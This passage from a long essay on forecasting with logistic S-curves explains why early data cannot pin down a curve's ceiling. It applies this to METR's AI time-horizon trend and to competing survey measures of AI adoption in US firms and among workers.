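Three equally spaced observations are enough to calculate a logistic curve's ceiling, and Verhulst used three population counts for Belgium this way. Suppose surveys three years apart find shares of 5%, 12% and 25%. The ceiling is then 69%. If the third survey had found 24%, the ceiling would be 54%. At 26% it would be 96%, and at 27% it would be 152%, which is impossible for a share. At 28.8% the share has grown by the same factor twice, so the curve is exponential and has no ceiling. All of these values for the third share lie within the ordinary sampling error of one survey.

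Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable in the strict sense, because perfect data would determine it. With real data it is only weakly identifiable, because small errors in the data cause large errors in the estimated ceiling.

### Growth and damping

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by splitting the growth equation into two parts:

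dy/dt = k·y·H(y)

Here y is the level reached, k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 to zero at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H = 1 − y/L, where L is the ceiling. While y is small, H is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so early data contain a lot of information about k but almost none about H. The midpoint is where y·H(y) is largest. Both the ceiling and the midpoint therefore depend on values of H at levels of y that the early data don't reach.

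A forecaster can also offset stronger damping with a higher growth rate. In the example above, the curve with the 30% ceiling has much stronger damping than the others, but also a higher growth rate.

For some curves, even unlimited, error-free early data could not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where damping is absent until y reaches half the ceiling L and then increases steadily. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until each reaches half its own ceiling.

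Even data from past the midpoint do not fix the ceiling unless the forecaster knows that the curve is symmetrical. Suppose a technology's share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% until it reaches 50%. If its proportional growth rate then falls three times as much per point of share gained as it did before, growth stops at 67%.

Sandberg and colleagues also cite a sensitivity analysis by Daly and colleagues, which found that early data are informative about the growth rate but hardly at all about the ceiling, and that the reverse is true after the midpoint.

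Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve with ceiling L, midpoint m and growth rate b is approximately L·e^(b(t − m)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time, ln 2/b years, therefore leaves the early curve almost unchanged. If the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the midpoint will be wrong by about three and a third doubling times, or a little over three years for a technology that doubles every year. The midpoint is easier to get roughly right than the ceiling, particularly when growth is fast.

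### Why fitted midpoints land near the present

In one test, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion spreading from person to person and fitted a logistic curve to the case count at successive dates. The fits were very unstable until the middle of the outbreak. The estimated midpoint kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real midpoint at about day 20. Before then, a forecaster who refitted the curve every day would have predicted each day that growth was about to slow.

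A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so if the fitted midpoint is close to today, the fitted ceiling is close to twice today's level. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards this value. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the real ceiling, as long as damping increases at least in proportion to the level reached. If damping sets in quickly at the start, the estimate is an upper bound instead.

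The rule fits the history of cars and internet hosts, where the fitted ceilings were far too low. It is less useful for market shares. Marchetti's forecast for Japan's share of car exports and a logistic forecast for electric cars were both much too high.

Another of their simulations shows why early adopters may be a poor guide to everyone else. It divides the population into groups of 10% and 90%. In one version, 80% of the larger group is immune. In the other, people in the larger group take ten days to become infectious instead of one. The two versions produce the same number of cases for 18 days, then diverge sharply. Sandberg and colleagues write that forecasts from the first 18 days would, and should, have been identical.

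In the usual account of how technologies spread, innovators and early adopters buy first, and a more cautious majority follows. If the majority decides in a different way, data on the first buyers contain no information about whether or when it will buy.

Forecasts of peak oil are the longest-running example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve to oil production, which is equivalent to fitting an S-curve to the cumulative total. He predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 in the world. American production did peak in 1970, though it passed that level in 2018. The world peak did not come, and Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts that it would come soon. Oil suited the method because production records are long and the amount in the ground is finite. But nobody knew how much would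 be worth extracting, and that amount sets the ceiling.

The same errors appeared much faster in forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 forecast a peak in late October of that year and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times that forecast.

These errors matter more than their size suggests. Sandberg and colleagues point out that decisions often depend on when growth slows, while the exact ceiling matters later and less.

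### How much of the curve is enough

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis added random errors to artificial logistic data and made about 35,000 fits to see how well each one recovered the true curve. Modis's rule of thumb from this work is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate nine times out of ten.

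The errors grow quickly when the data cover less than half of the curve. The table below, calculated from standard statistical theory, assumes a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 and one observation a year, starting at 1.8% of the ceiling. Each observation has an independent random error of 5%, so a share of 10% might be measured as 9.5% or 10.5%.

| Part of the ceiling reached | Observations | Typical error in the estimated ceiling |
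|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6 | A factor of 2.7 |
| 27% | 7 | A factor of 1.7 |
| 38% | 8 | A factor of 1.3 |
| 50% | 9 | A factor of 1.2 |
| 82% | 12 | 6% |

About a third of estimates would miss by more than this. The first row is probably too optimistic, because some samples with so little data would show no slowing and so give no ceiling. With errors of 10%, the typical error at the halfway stage would be about 40%, so the rule of thumb is too optimistic for a record of nine points.

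These calculations also assume that the curve is logistic, and a fit can look precise under that assumption. For the Catalan solar data, which ran to 87% of the fitted ceiling, Callau-Boix and colleagues reported a margin of 1% for the ceiling and about a week for the midpoint. Those margins measure only the scatter of the points around the curve. They don't account for a change in subsidies or electricity prices that would alter how many households are willing to install panels.

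A COVID-19 study proposed that forecasts become reliable once the count passes a third of the ceiling. This rule is hard to apply because the forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the count has passed a third of it. Sandberg and colleagues note that the study itself greatly underestimated the ceiling.

Logistic fits also tend to put the ceiling too low, as their tendency to place it near twice the current level would suggest. Sandberg and colleagues repeat Modis's remedy, which is to make several fits that weight the data points differently and keep the one with the highest ceiling. That is usually the fit that gives the most weight to recent points, since they contain most of the information about slowing. This is a reasonable correction for a known bias, but it adds no information about the ceiling.

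### Why a good fit does not select the curve

In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested whether forecasters can choose between candidate curves by how well they fit. They used simulated data, so they knew which process had produced each series. They concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification", because the series did not contain enough evidence to recognize the right model. They called simply choosing a model and forecasting with it "difficult, if not impossible, to put into practice".

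The internet host forecasts are a good real example. The logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Gompertz curve and forecast much worse.

Restricting the choice to one family of curves makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. A logistic curve has only three parameters, so fitting one by computer always produces a ceiling, often with a narrow margin of error. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty" because the precision comes from the assumed formula, not the data.

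### What AI time horizons measure

The best-known trend in AI capability has the same problem, and forecasters have argued over whether it is logistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a human. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

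*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures AI time horizons. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with an automatic check for success. Several engineers, usually about four, attempted each task, and METR used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid attempts, METR used an expert's estimate. The AIs then tried the same tasks repeatedly. METR fitted a curve to each AI's success rate at different task lengths and read off the length at which the curve crossed 50%.

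Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

They do not dispute the exponential trend, which they describe as entirely empirical because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. They also estimated each AI's ability directly from its pattern of successes and failures, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general software ability than of task length in hours.

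The midpoint of a fitted S-curve depends on the scale, and capability, unlike market share, has no natural scale. Suppose an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, grows exponentially and then more slowly, but still faster than a straight line. Its growth is still accelerating on a chart in hours but already slowing on a chart in log-hours. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, the date of the midpoint depends partly on which one the forecaster chooses.

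### A logistic curve for AI capability

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for the 15 AIs that were the best when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had also tried a logistic fit and found a midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues argued that a plateau was plausible, but said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast.

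They did not state the ceiling this implies, but we can estimate it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling was between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two components, to explain why growth could look exponential and still be about to stop:

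h = γ₁·B·(1 + γ₂·R)

Here h is the time horizon, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, B is the ability of the base model, and R is the ability that reasoning training adds. B and R both follow logistic curves over time, and R is zero for AIs that do not reason. As the base models approached their ceiling, reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This is a version of Metcalfe's point that one logistic can build on another.

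Ge and colleagues proved that if a capability is the product of several logistic components with evenly spaced midpoints, it grows exponentially until the first midpoint. The growth rate then falls as each component passes its midpoint, and the capability levels off after the last one has passed. Exponential growth continues only if people keep inventing new components. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

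The typical errors below, in minutes, are the square roots of each curve's mean squared error against METR's horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) | What the fit minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 | Errors in the horizon |
| Two components, logistic | 204 | 14 | Errors in predicted task success |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Errors in the logarithm of the horizon |
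| Two components, flexible spline | 512 | 23 | Errors in predicted task success |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | 54 | Errors in predicted task success |

The comparison is unfair because the single logistic curve did best on the measure that its own fit had minimized, squared error in minutes. METR's curve minimized errors on a logarithmic scale, where missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak AI as for a strong one. In minutes, only the strongest AIs matter much. Suppose that one curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 12 minutes instead of 4, and another misses GPT-5's by 10%. In minutes, the squared error for GPT-5 is about three times as large as the one for GPT-4. On the logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 is over a hundred times as large as the one for GPT-5.

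The June 2025 midpoint depends mainly on the few AIs released in 2025. Over a few months, an exponential, a straight line and the middle of a logistic curve look much the same. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. The two-component models also have more parameters than METR's straight line. The statistical argument for a plateau is therefore weak, although Ge and colleagues were right that the data could not rule one out. Jonas Moss argued the same month that METR's data could not distinguish between trajectories.

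### What happened to the plateau

AIs had already exceeded the implied ceiling by the time the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days after the last AI in the data, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. The margin of error was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is above the ceiling.

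The two-component model lasted longer because its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and predicted a plateau only after that. METR's next large update came on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported evaluations of public models and concluded that the models' capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

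Other evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic from early November, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

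To their credit, Ge and colleagues gave dates, so we can see that the plateau did not come when they expected it. A defender of the two-component model could reply that a new breakthrough must have arrived, but that is the same excuse as saying that conditions changed.

The exponential forecasts also missed, in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. By early March she thought that was much too low. Fitting an exponential avoids guessing a ceiling, but the growth rate can still change.

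Growth on a benchmark can also overstate or understate progress elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures for work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. An S-curve for benchmark horizons might not have the same ceiling or midpoint as one for useful work.

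A benchmark can also create a plateau. By early 2026 the best AIs could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which is why Opus 4.6's margin of error was so wide. If METR had not added longer tasks, the measured horizons might have levelled off while AIs kept improving, much as the limits of the surveys helped to flatten the count of internet hosts. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not keep the old relationship between length and difficulty, so later parts of the chart could be unusually flat or steep for reasons unrelated to progress.

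The growth rate is the most reliable part of the trend. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AIs with a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. We would expect this from Sandberg and colleagues' analysis, because early data can determine how fast something is growing but not when it will stop.

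### What a forecaster can do

The most effective remedy is to estimate the ceiling from evidence outside the time series. Some quantities have an obvious upper limit, such as 100% for the share of people online, but growth can level off below that limit. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a disease, which cannot infect more than the whole population. In the simplest models, it stops spreading rapidly once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That fraction is 50% if R₀ is 2 and 67% if R₀ is 3, and R₀ is itself uncertain early in an epidemic. A technology forecaster similarly has to find out who could use the product and who would gain from it. Griliches did this when he explained the low ceilings for hybrid corn by low yields.

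Outside evidence about the growth rate also helps, but less than it might seem. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy observations from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. However, they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so even data that contained no information would have given the right answer on average. The estimates were also more spread out when they knew the growth rate (0.19) than when they had to estimate it (0.14).

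It also helps to fit several curves. These are the shares that six curves forecast ten years after the second observation in the 5%-to-12% example:

| Ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 51% |
| 60% | 53% | 41% |
| 30% | 29% | 27% |

The logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% and the Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% give similar forecasts, 53% and 51%, but by then the first is close to its ceiling and the second is only about halfway to its own. Two forecasters using these curves could agree about the next ten years and disagree widely about what follows.

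Averaging the six numbers may not help much, because curves fitted to the same few early points all lack the same information, so their errors will often be in the same direction. *Forecasting*, a review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), reports that combined forecasts have performed well and that the best entries in a large forecasting competition used them, but that combining works best when the errors of the different methods are not highly correlated. A better forecast is the full range, from 27% to 77%, stated with the ceilings it assumes. If outside evidence rules out a ceiling of 30%, the range narrows to between 41% and 77%.

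Finally, the forecaster can run out-of-sample tests by refitting the curve to data truncated at different dates and checking whether the estimated ceiling and midpoint change. If the midpoint moves later each time the record gets longer, as it did in the contagion simulation, the data have not yet determined it. The test needs no new data, but a stable result is only weak evidence, since the estimated ceiling can hold steady for years and then rise when the product improves.

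METR's horizons fail this test. A logistic curve through the estimate for Opus 4.6 needs a ceiling above 12 hours, so its midpoint must be above 6 hours. The best AI in November 2025 had a horizon of about 5 hours, so adding two AIs to the data moves the midpoint from June 2025 to the following winter at the earliest.

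## Choosing a measure of AI adoption

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. A forecaster has to choose a measure before fitting a curve, because the share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who use it can have different ceilings and midpoints.

Allen (2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI (Business Trends and Outlook Survey). A team of economists asks workers every quarter whether they use generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey). The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives about their firms (Survey of Business Uncertainty). The table adds an index that Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, compiles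 from its customers' payments. The October figure comes from Kharazian's (2026) *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The latest Census figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Series | Population | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, except farms | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
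| Census Bureau | Same | Same | Early May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Census Bureau | Same | Same, but the question now says "Super Intelligence" | Early November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18–64 | Use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US workers, grouped by employer | Work at a firm whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |
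| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | Paid for an AI product that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Four-country executive survey | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executives report that the firm uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |

The international figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. It is a single survey, so it gives a level of adoption but no trend. McKinsey surveyed more countries in 2026 and got a figure of nearly nine in ten. But 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), so its figure is a poor guide to ordinary firms.

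### Counting firms or workers

The AI adoption rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts firms or employees. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% by number of firms and 56% weighted by employment.

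Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees had a slightly higher rate than those with five to 19.

Weighting explains only part of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised adoption from 18% to 32%, still 46 percentage points below the executives' 78%. Census respondents who don't know whether their firm uses AI also explain little of the gap. Allen reports that 10% to 11% answered that they did not know, so adoption would reach only about 29% of firms even if all of these firms used AI. Allen suggests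 that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

The Census survey probably misses a good deal of use. Bonney and colleagues also asked firms whether their workers used AI in their tasks, which can happen without the firm formally adopting it. The firms that said yes made up 23% of all firms and 41% of employment. But in the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of all workers said they had used generative AI for work in the past week. If all of them worked at those firms, about 86% of the employees there would have to use it every week. That is hard to believe, since only one or two occupations have adoption rates that high. The two surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, but that alone can't explain so large a mismatch. The executives' figure is easier to reconcile with the workers' answers,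 because it implies that about half the employees at adopting firms use AI.

Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Census survey, according to Bonney and colleagues. The low response rate may bias the estimated level of adoption in either direction, but this matters less for a forecast if the same kinds of business keep responding.

### Recent use, payment and free tools

The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI use in the past two weeks, while the workers' survey has no time limit. This difference can greatly affect measured adoption. In a different Census survey, 55% of workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks (Census Bureau, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). But 30% of these users had not used it in the past week, and only 24% had used it every day. So about 39% of all workers had used AI in the past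 week, and 13% had used it daily.

The Real-Time Population Survey's estimate is nearly the same. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* Most of the difference between the surveys' headline figures of 55% and 45% disappears once both cover the same week.

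Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's memory or idea of what AI is, but it counts subscriptions that nobody uses and misses free tools. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts Google's adoption at 4.3% of businesses in December 2025 but says this is probably too low, because many firms get Gemini for free with their office software. Ramp's index also misses AI features inside other software and purchases made without Ramp.

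Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. The index covers more than 85,000 of them, but a large sample does not correct for who chose to become a customer. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overlooks this when it summarizes the index as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, although the Census Bureau found that fewer than a quarter used it at the time. A forecaster can still use the index to study how paid adoption grows among firms like Ramp's customers, but growth in the index may partly reflect new customers who differ from the old ones.

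### How a change of question doubled adoption

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% that fall to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives 10% for the second survey in October 2025, the last with this wording.

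In November the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the next survey found that 17.3% of businesses used AI. The share nearly doubled in a few weeks mainly because the question had changed. Ramp quotes the Bureau's explanation that, under the old wording, some respondents did not see themselves as producing goods or services, and others answered no even though they used AI for work such as hiring or accounting.

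The change raised measured adoption by 0.63 on the log-odds scale of the substitution models, more than the 0.56 added by real growth over the year to September 2025. A forecaster who joined the two series would therefore have added more than a year of growth that never happened. If the forecaster used just the first and last points and assumed a ceiling of 100%, the error would cut the estimated takeover time from almost nine years to less than six.

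A single conversion factor cannot make the old figures comparable with the new ones, because the jump varied by industry. Allen calculates that reported adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The new wording also raises the maximum possible adoption rate, since a business that does not think it produces goods or services could never have answered yes to the old question. The sensible approach is to fit the two series separately, although only about a year of data uses the new wording.

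In October 2025, 14% of businesses expected to be using AI to produce goods or services within six months, but the Bureau then changed the wording of its question, so nobody can check that forecast. Businesses have otherwise predicted their own use well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June was in line with that. Under the new wording, 22% of businesses surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected to use AI within six months, and between 20.6% and 21.8% were using it from late May to late July 2026.

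Ramp had argued for nearly a year that the old question undercounted AI use, and its economist supported the change. A Census economist who worked on the survey opposed it because it would force the Bureau to restart its data series. Both were right, since the old question was a poor measure but forecasting requires a consistent one. The wording explains only part of the gap between Ramp's and the Bureau's estimates. Ramp's figure for December 2025 was 46.6%, compared with 18% even under the Bureau's new question.

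Old data can also make adoption appear to be saturating when it isn't. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that showed AI adoption among large companies falling from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Under the new wording, adoption at companies of this size was about 30% by February 2026 and kept rising through October.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the September executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The Census question now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and its examples now include generative tools for marketing and coding. Adoption was 24.6% in the last survey with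 the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The figure often moves by half a point or more between surveys, so any overall effect of the change was small. But the unfamiliar words could have lowered reported adoption while the new examples raised it, so a forecaster should mark the break and check whether the trend changes after it.

The dates also need care, because sources can date the same figure differently. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives 19.8% for the period ending May 3, 2026, when the Bureau finished collecting answers. Kent Applied dates the figure April 19, the end of the two weeks that businesses were asked about.

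The survey of workers has used the same question since August 2024, which makes it the most consistent of these series. The figures for workers below come from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), and those for businesses are monthly averages of the Census surveys.

| Survey month | Workers using generative AI at work | Businesses using AI in any function |
|---|---|---|
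| August 2024 | 33.3% | Not asked |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | Not asked |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | Not asked |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | Not asked |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | Not asked |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 17.3% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 17.9% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 20.2% |

Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, so sampling error alone is around 1.6 percentage points either way. The drop in late 2024 may be only sampling error, but it still affects a fitted curve because two of the eight points come from a period with no apparent growth.

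### What the adoption rate hides

Most businesses that have adopted AI make only limited use of it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64% of adopters in the same survey had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI.

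Workers' use is similarly "widespread but shallow", as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) put it in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* The workers' survey, which they run, showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% had rates above 70%. Among individual tasks, reading documents for technical information had the highest rate, at 61%.

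The time each user spends on AI for work has stayed flat since late 2024, while the number of users has grown. The share of all work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, mostly because of new users. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Spending is far more concentrated. Kharazian estimates that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of what those businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. These are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their median spending was $10,200 per employee in October 2026, up 9% from September. Businesses in the top 10% spent $801, about the same as in September, and the median business spent $16.32, up 6%. That growth would be fast if it continued, but the amount is still very small. The 56.8%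 adoption rate therefore mostly describes businesses that buy very little AI, and it is a poor guide to where AI does the most work or poses the most risk.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that growth in ChatGPT Enterprise use up to March 2026 came both from new firms and from heavier use by existing ones. The sample includes only OpenAI's paying corporate customers, so this finding does not contradict the small budgets of Ramp's median business.

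Spending is also an imperfect measure of intensity, because prices change. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month, while businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. If the price fell that much at both companies, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens than the month before. A forecaster who looked only at spending would then see a plateau despite very rapid growth in the number of tokens bought.

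Bick and colleagues use a simple formula to show how adoption relates to the economic effect of AI. If ω_t is the share of all work that task t makes up, a_t is the share of workers doing that task who use AI for it, and g_t is the gain in their productivity, the overall gain is

Σ ω_t·a_t·g_t

where the sum covers all tasks. Suppose a task makes up 2% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 30% more productive. It adds 0.3% to output. Adoption could double without much effect if the new users gained little, and the effect could double with no new users if AI improved. An S-curve fitted to a_t would miss the second case completely.

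### What is the old technology?

Before applying a substitution model to AI, the forecaster has to decide what the unit of demand is and what AI is replacing.

**Firms without AI** are the easiest choice for the old technology, because the Census Bureau already publishes the share of firms with AI, and the remainder is the share without it. But being without AI is not a technology, and a firm that adopts AI usually keeps its staff, software and methods. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of adopters used AI only to help with tasks, and Tabarrok reports that only about 10% said AI had taken over a task that an employee used to do. Fisher and Pry's rule that a substitution goes to completion once it passes a few percent has no basis here, because most adopters are not replacing an older technology with AI. The same objection applies to the share of workers who use AI. Both series suit an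 adoption model such as the Bass model, with a ceiling that the forecaster has to estimate.

**Hours of human work.** Here the old technology is a person doing the task without AI. The share of work hours in which people use AI, 6.3%, has a fixed denominator, but those hours still contain human work. The time that AI saves is closer to substitution. Workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6%. If H_AI is the number of hours people would have needed for the work AI does, and H_h is the number they still work, then

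f = H_AI / (H_AI + H_h)

and the savings put f at a little over 2%. This is the best available series for a substitution model, but it has serious weaknesses. Workers are guessing how long a task would have taken, and they may not know about work that AI does without them. Some AI output is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Tabarrok reports that 11% of adopting firms used AI for a task no one had been doing, and counting its full human time would exaggerate the substitution. A share of 2% is also where Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected the early growth of a new technology to slow, so by their rule the useful data have barely begun.

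**Code and customer queries** come closest to the cases that suited Fisher and Pry, such as steel. AI replaces a human programmer or agent, who is the old technology in the model, and its share of the work has a natural upper limit of 100%. Counting lines of code favors AI, which can quickly produce many lines, including some that a programmer later deletes. For queries, a company should count those that AI resolves without passing the customer to a person. AI will probably take over the easy queries first, so early growth may be a poor guide to later growth.

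None of the surveys above measures either share. Ramp's new data on departments don't either, because they show each department's share of AI spending, not the share of code that AI writes or of queries that it answers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

Records of chatbot conversations have the same limitation, because they contain nothing about work that people do without AI. To calculate AI's share of a task, a forecaster also needs a count of that work. The records can also give a wrong picture of what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues found that researchers in one study had classified over 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. People in many jobs edit text as part of other work, such as preparing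 a legal brief or a research report, and the researchers usually could not see the user's occupation.

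## Fitting the models to AI adoption data

The Census Bureau's old question, about AI used to produce goods or services, gives the simplest fit. Allen reports that the share of firms answering yes grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, so it rose from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds went from ln(0.057/0.943) = −2.806 to ln(0.096/0.904) = −2.242. This gives a growth rate b of 0.56 a year and a takeover time of 7.8 years. The share would reach 50% after another 2.242/0.56 = 4 years, in the autumn of 2029.

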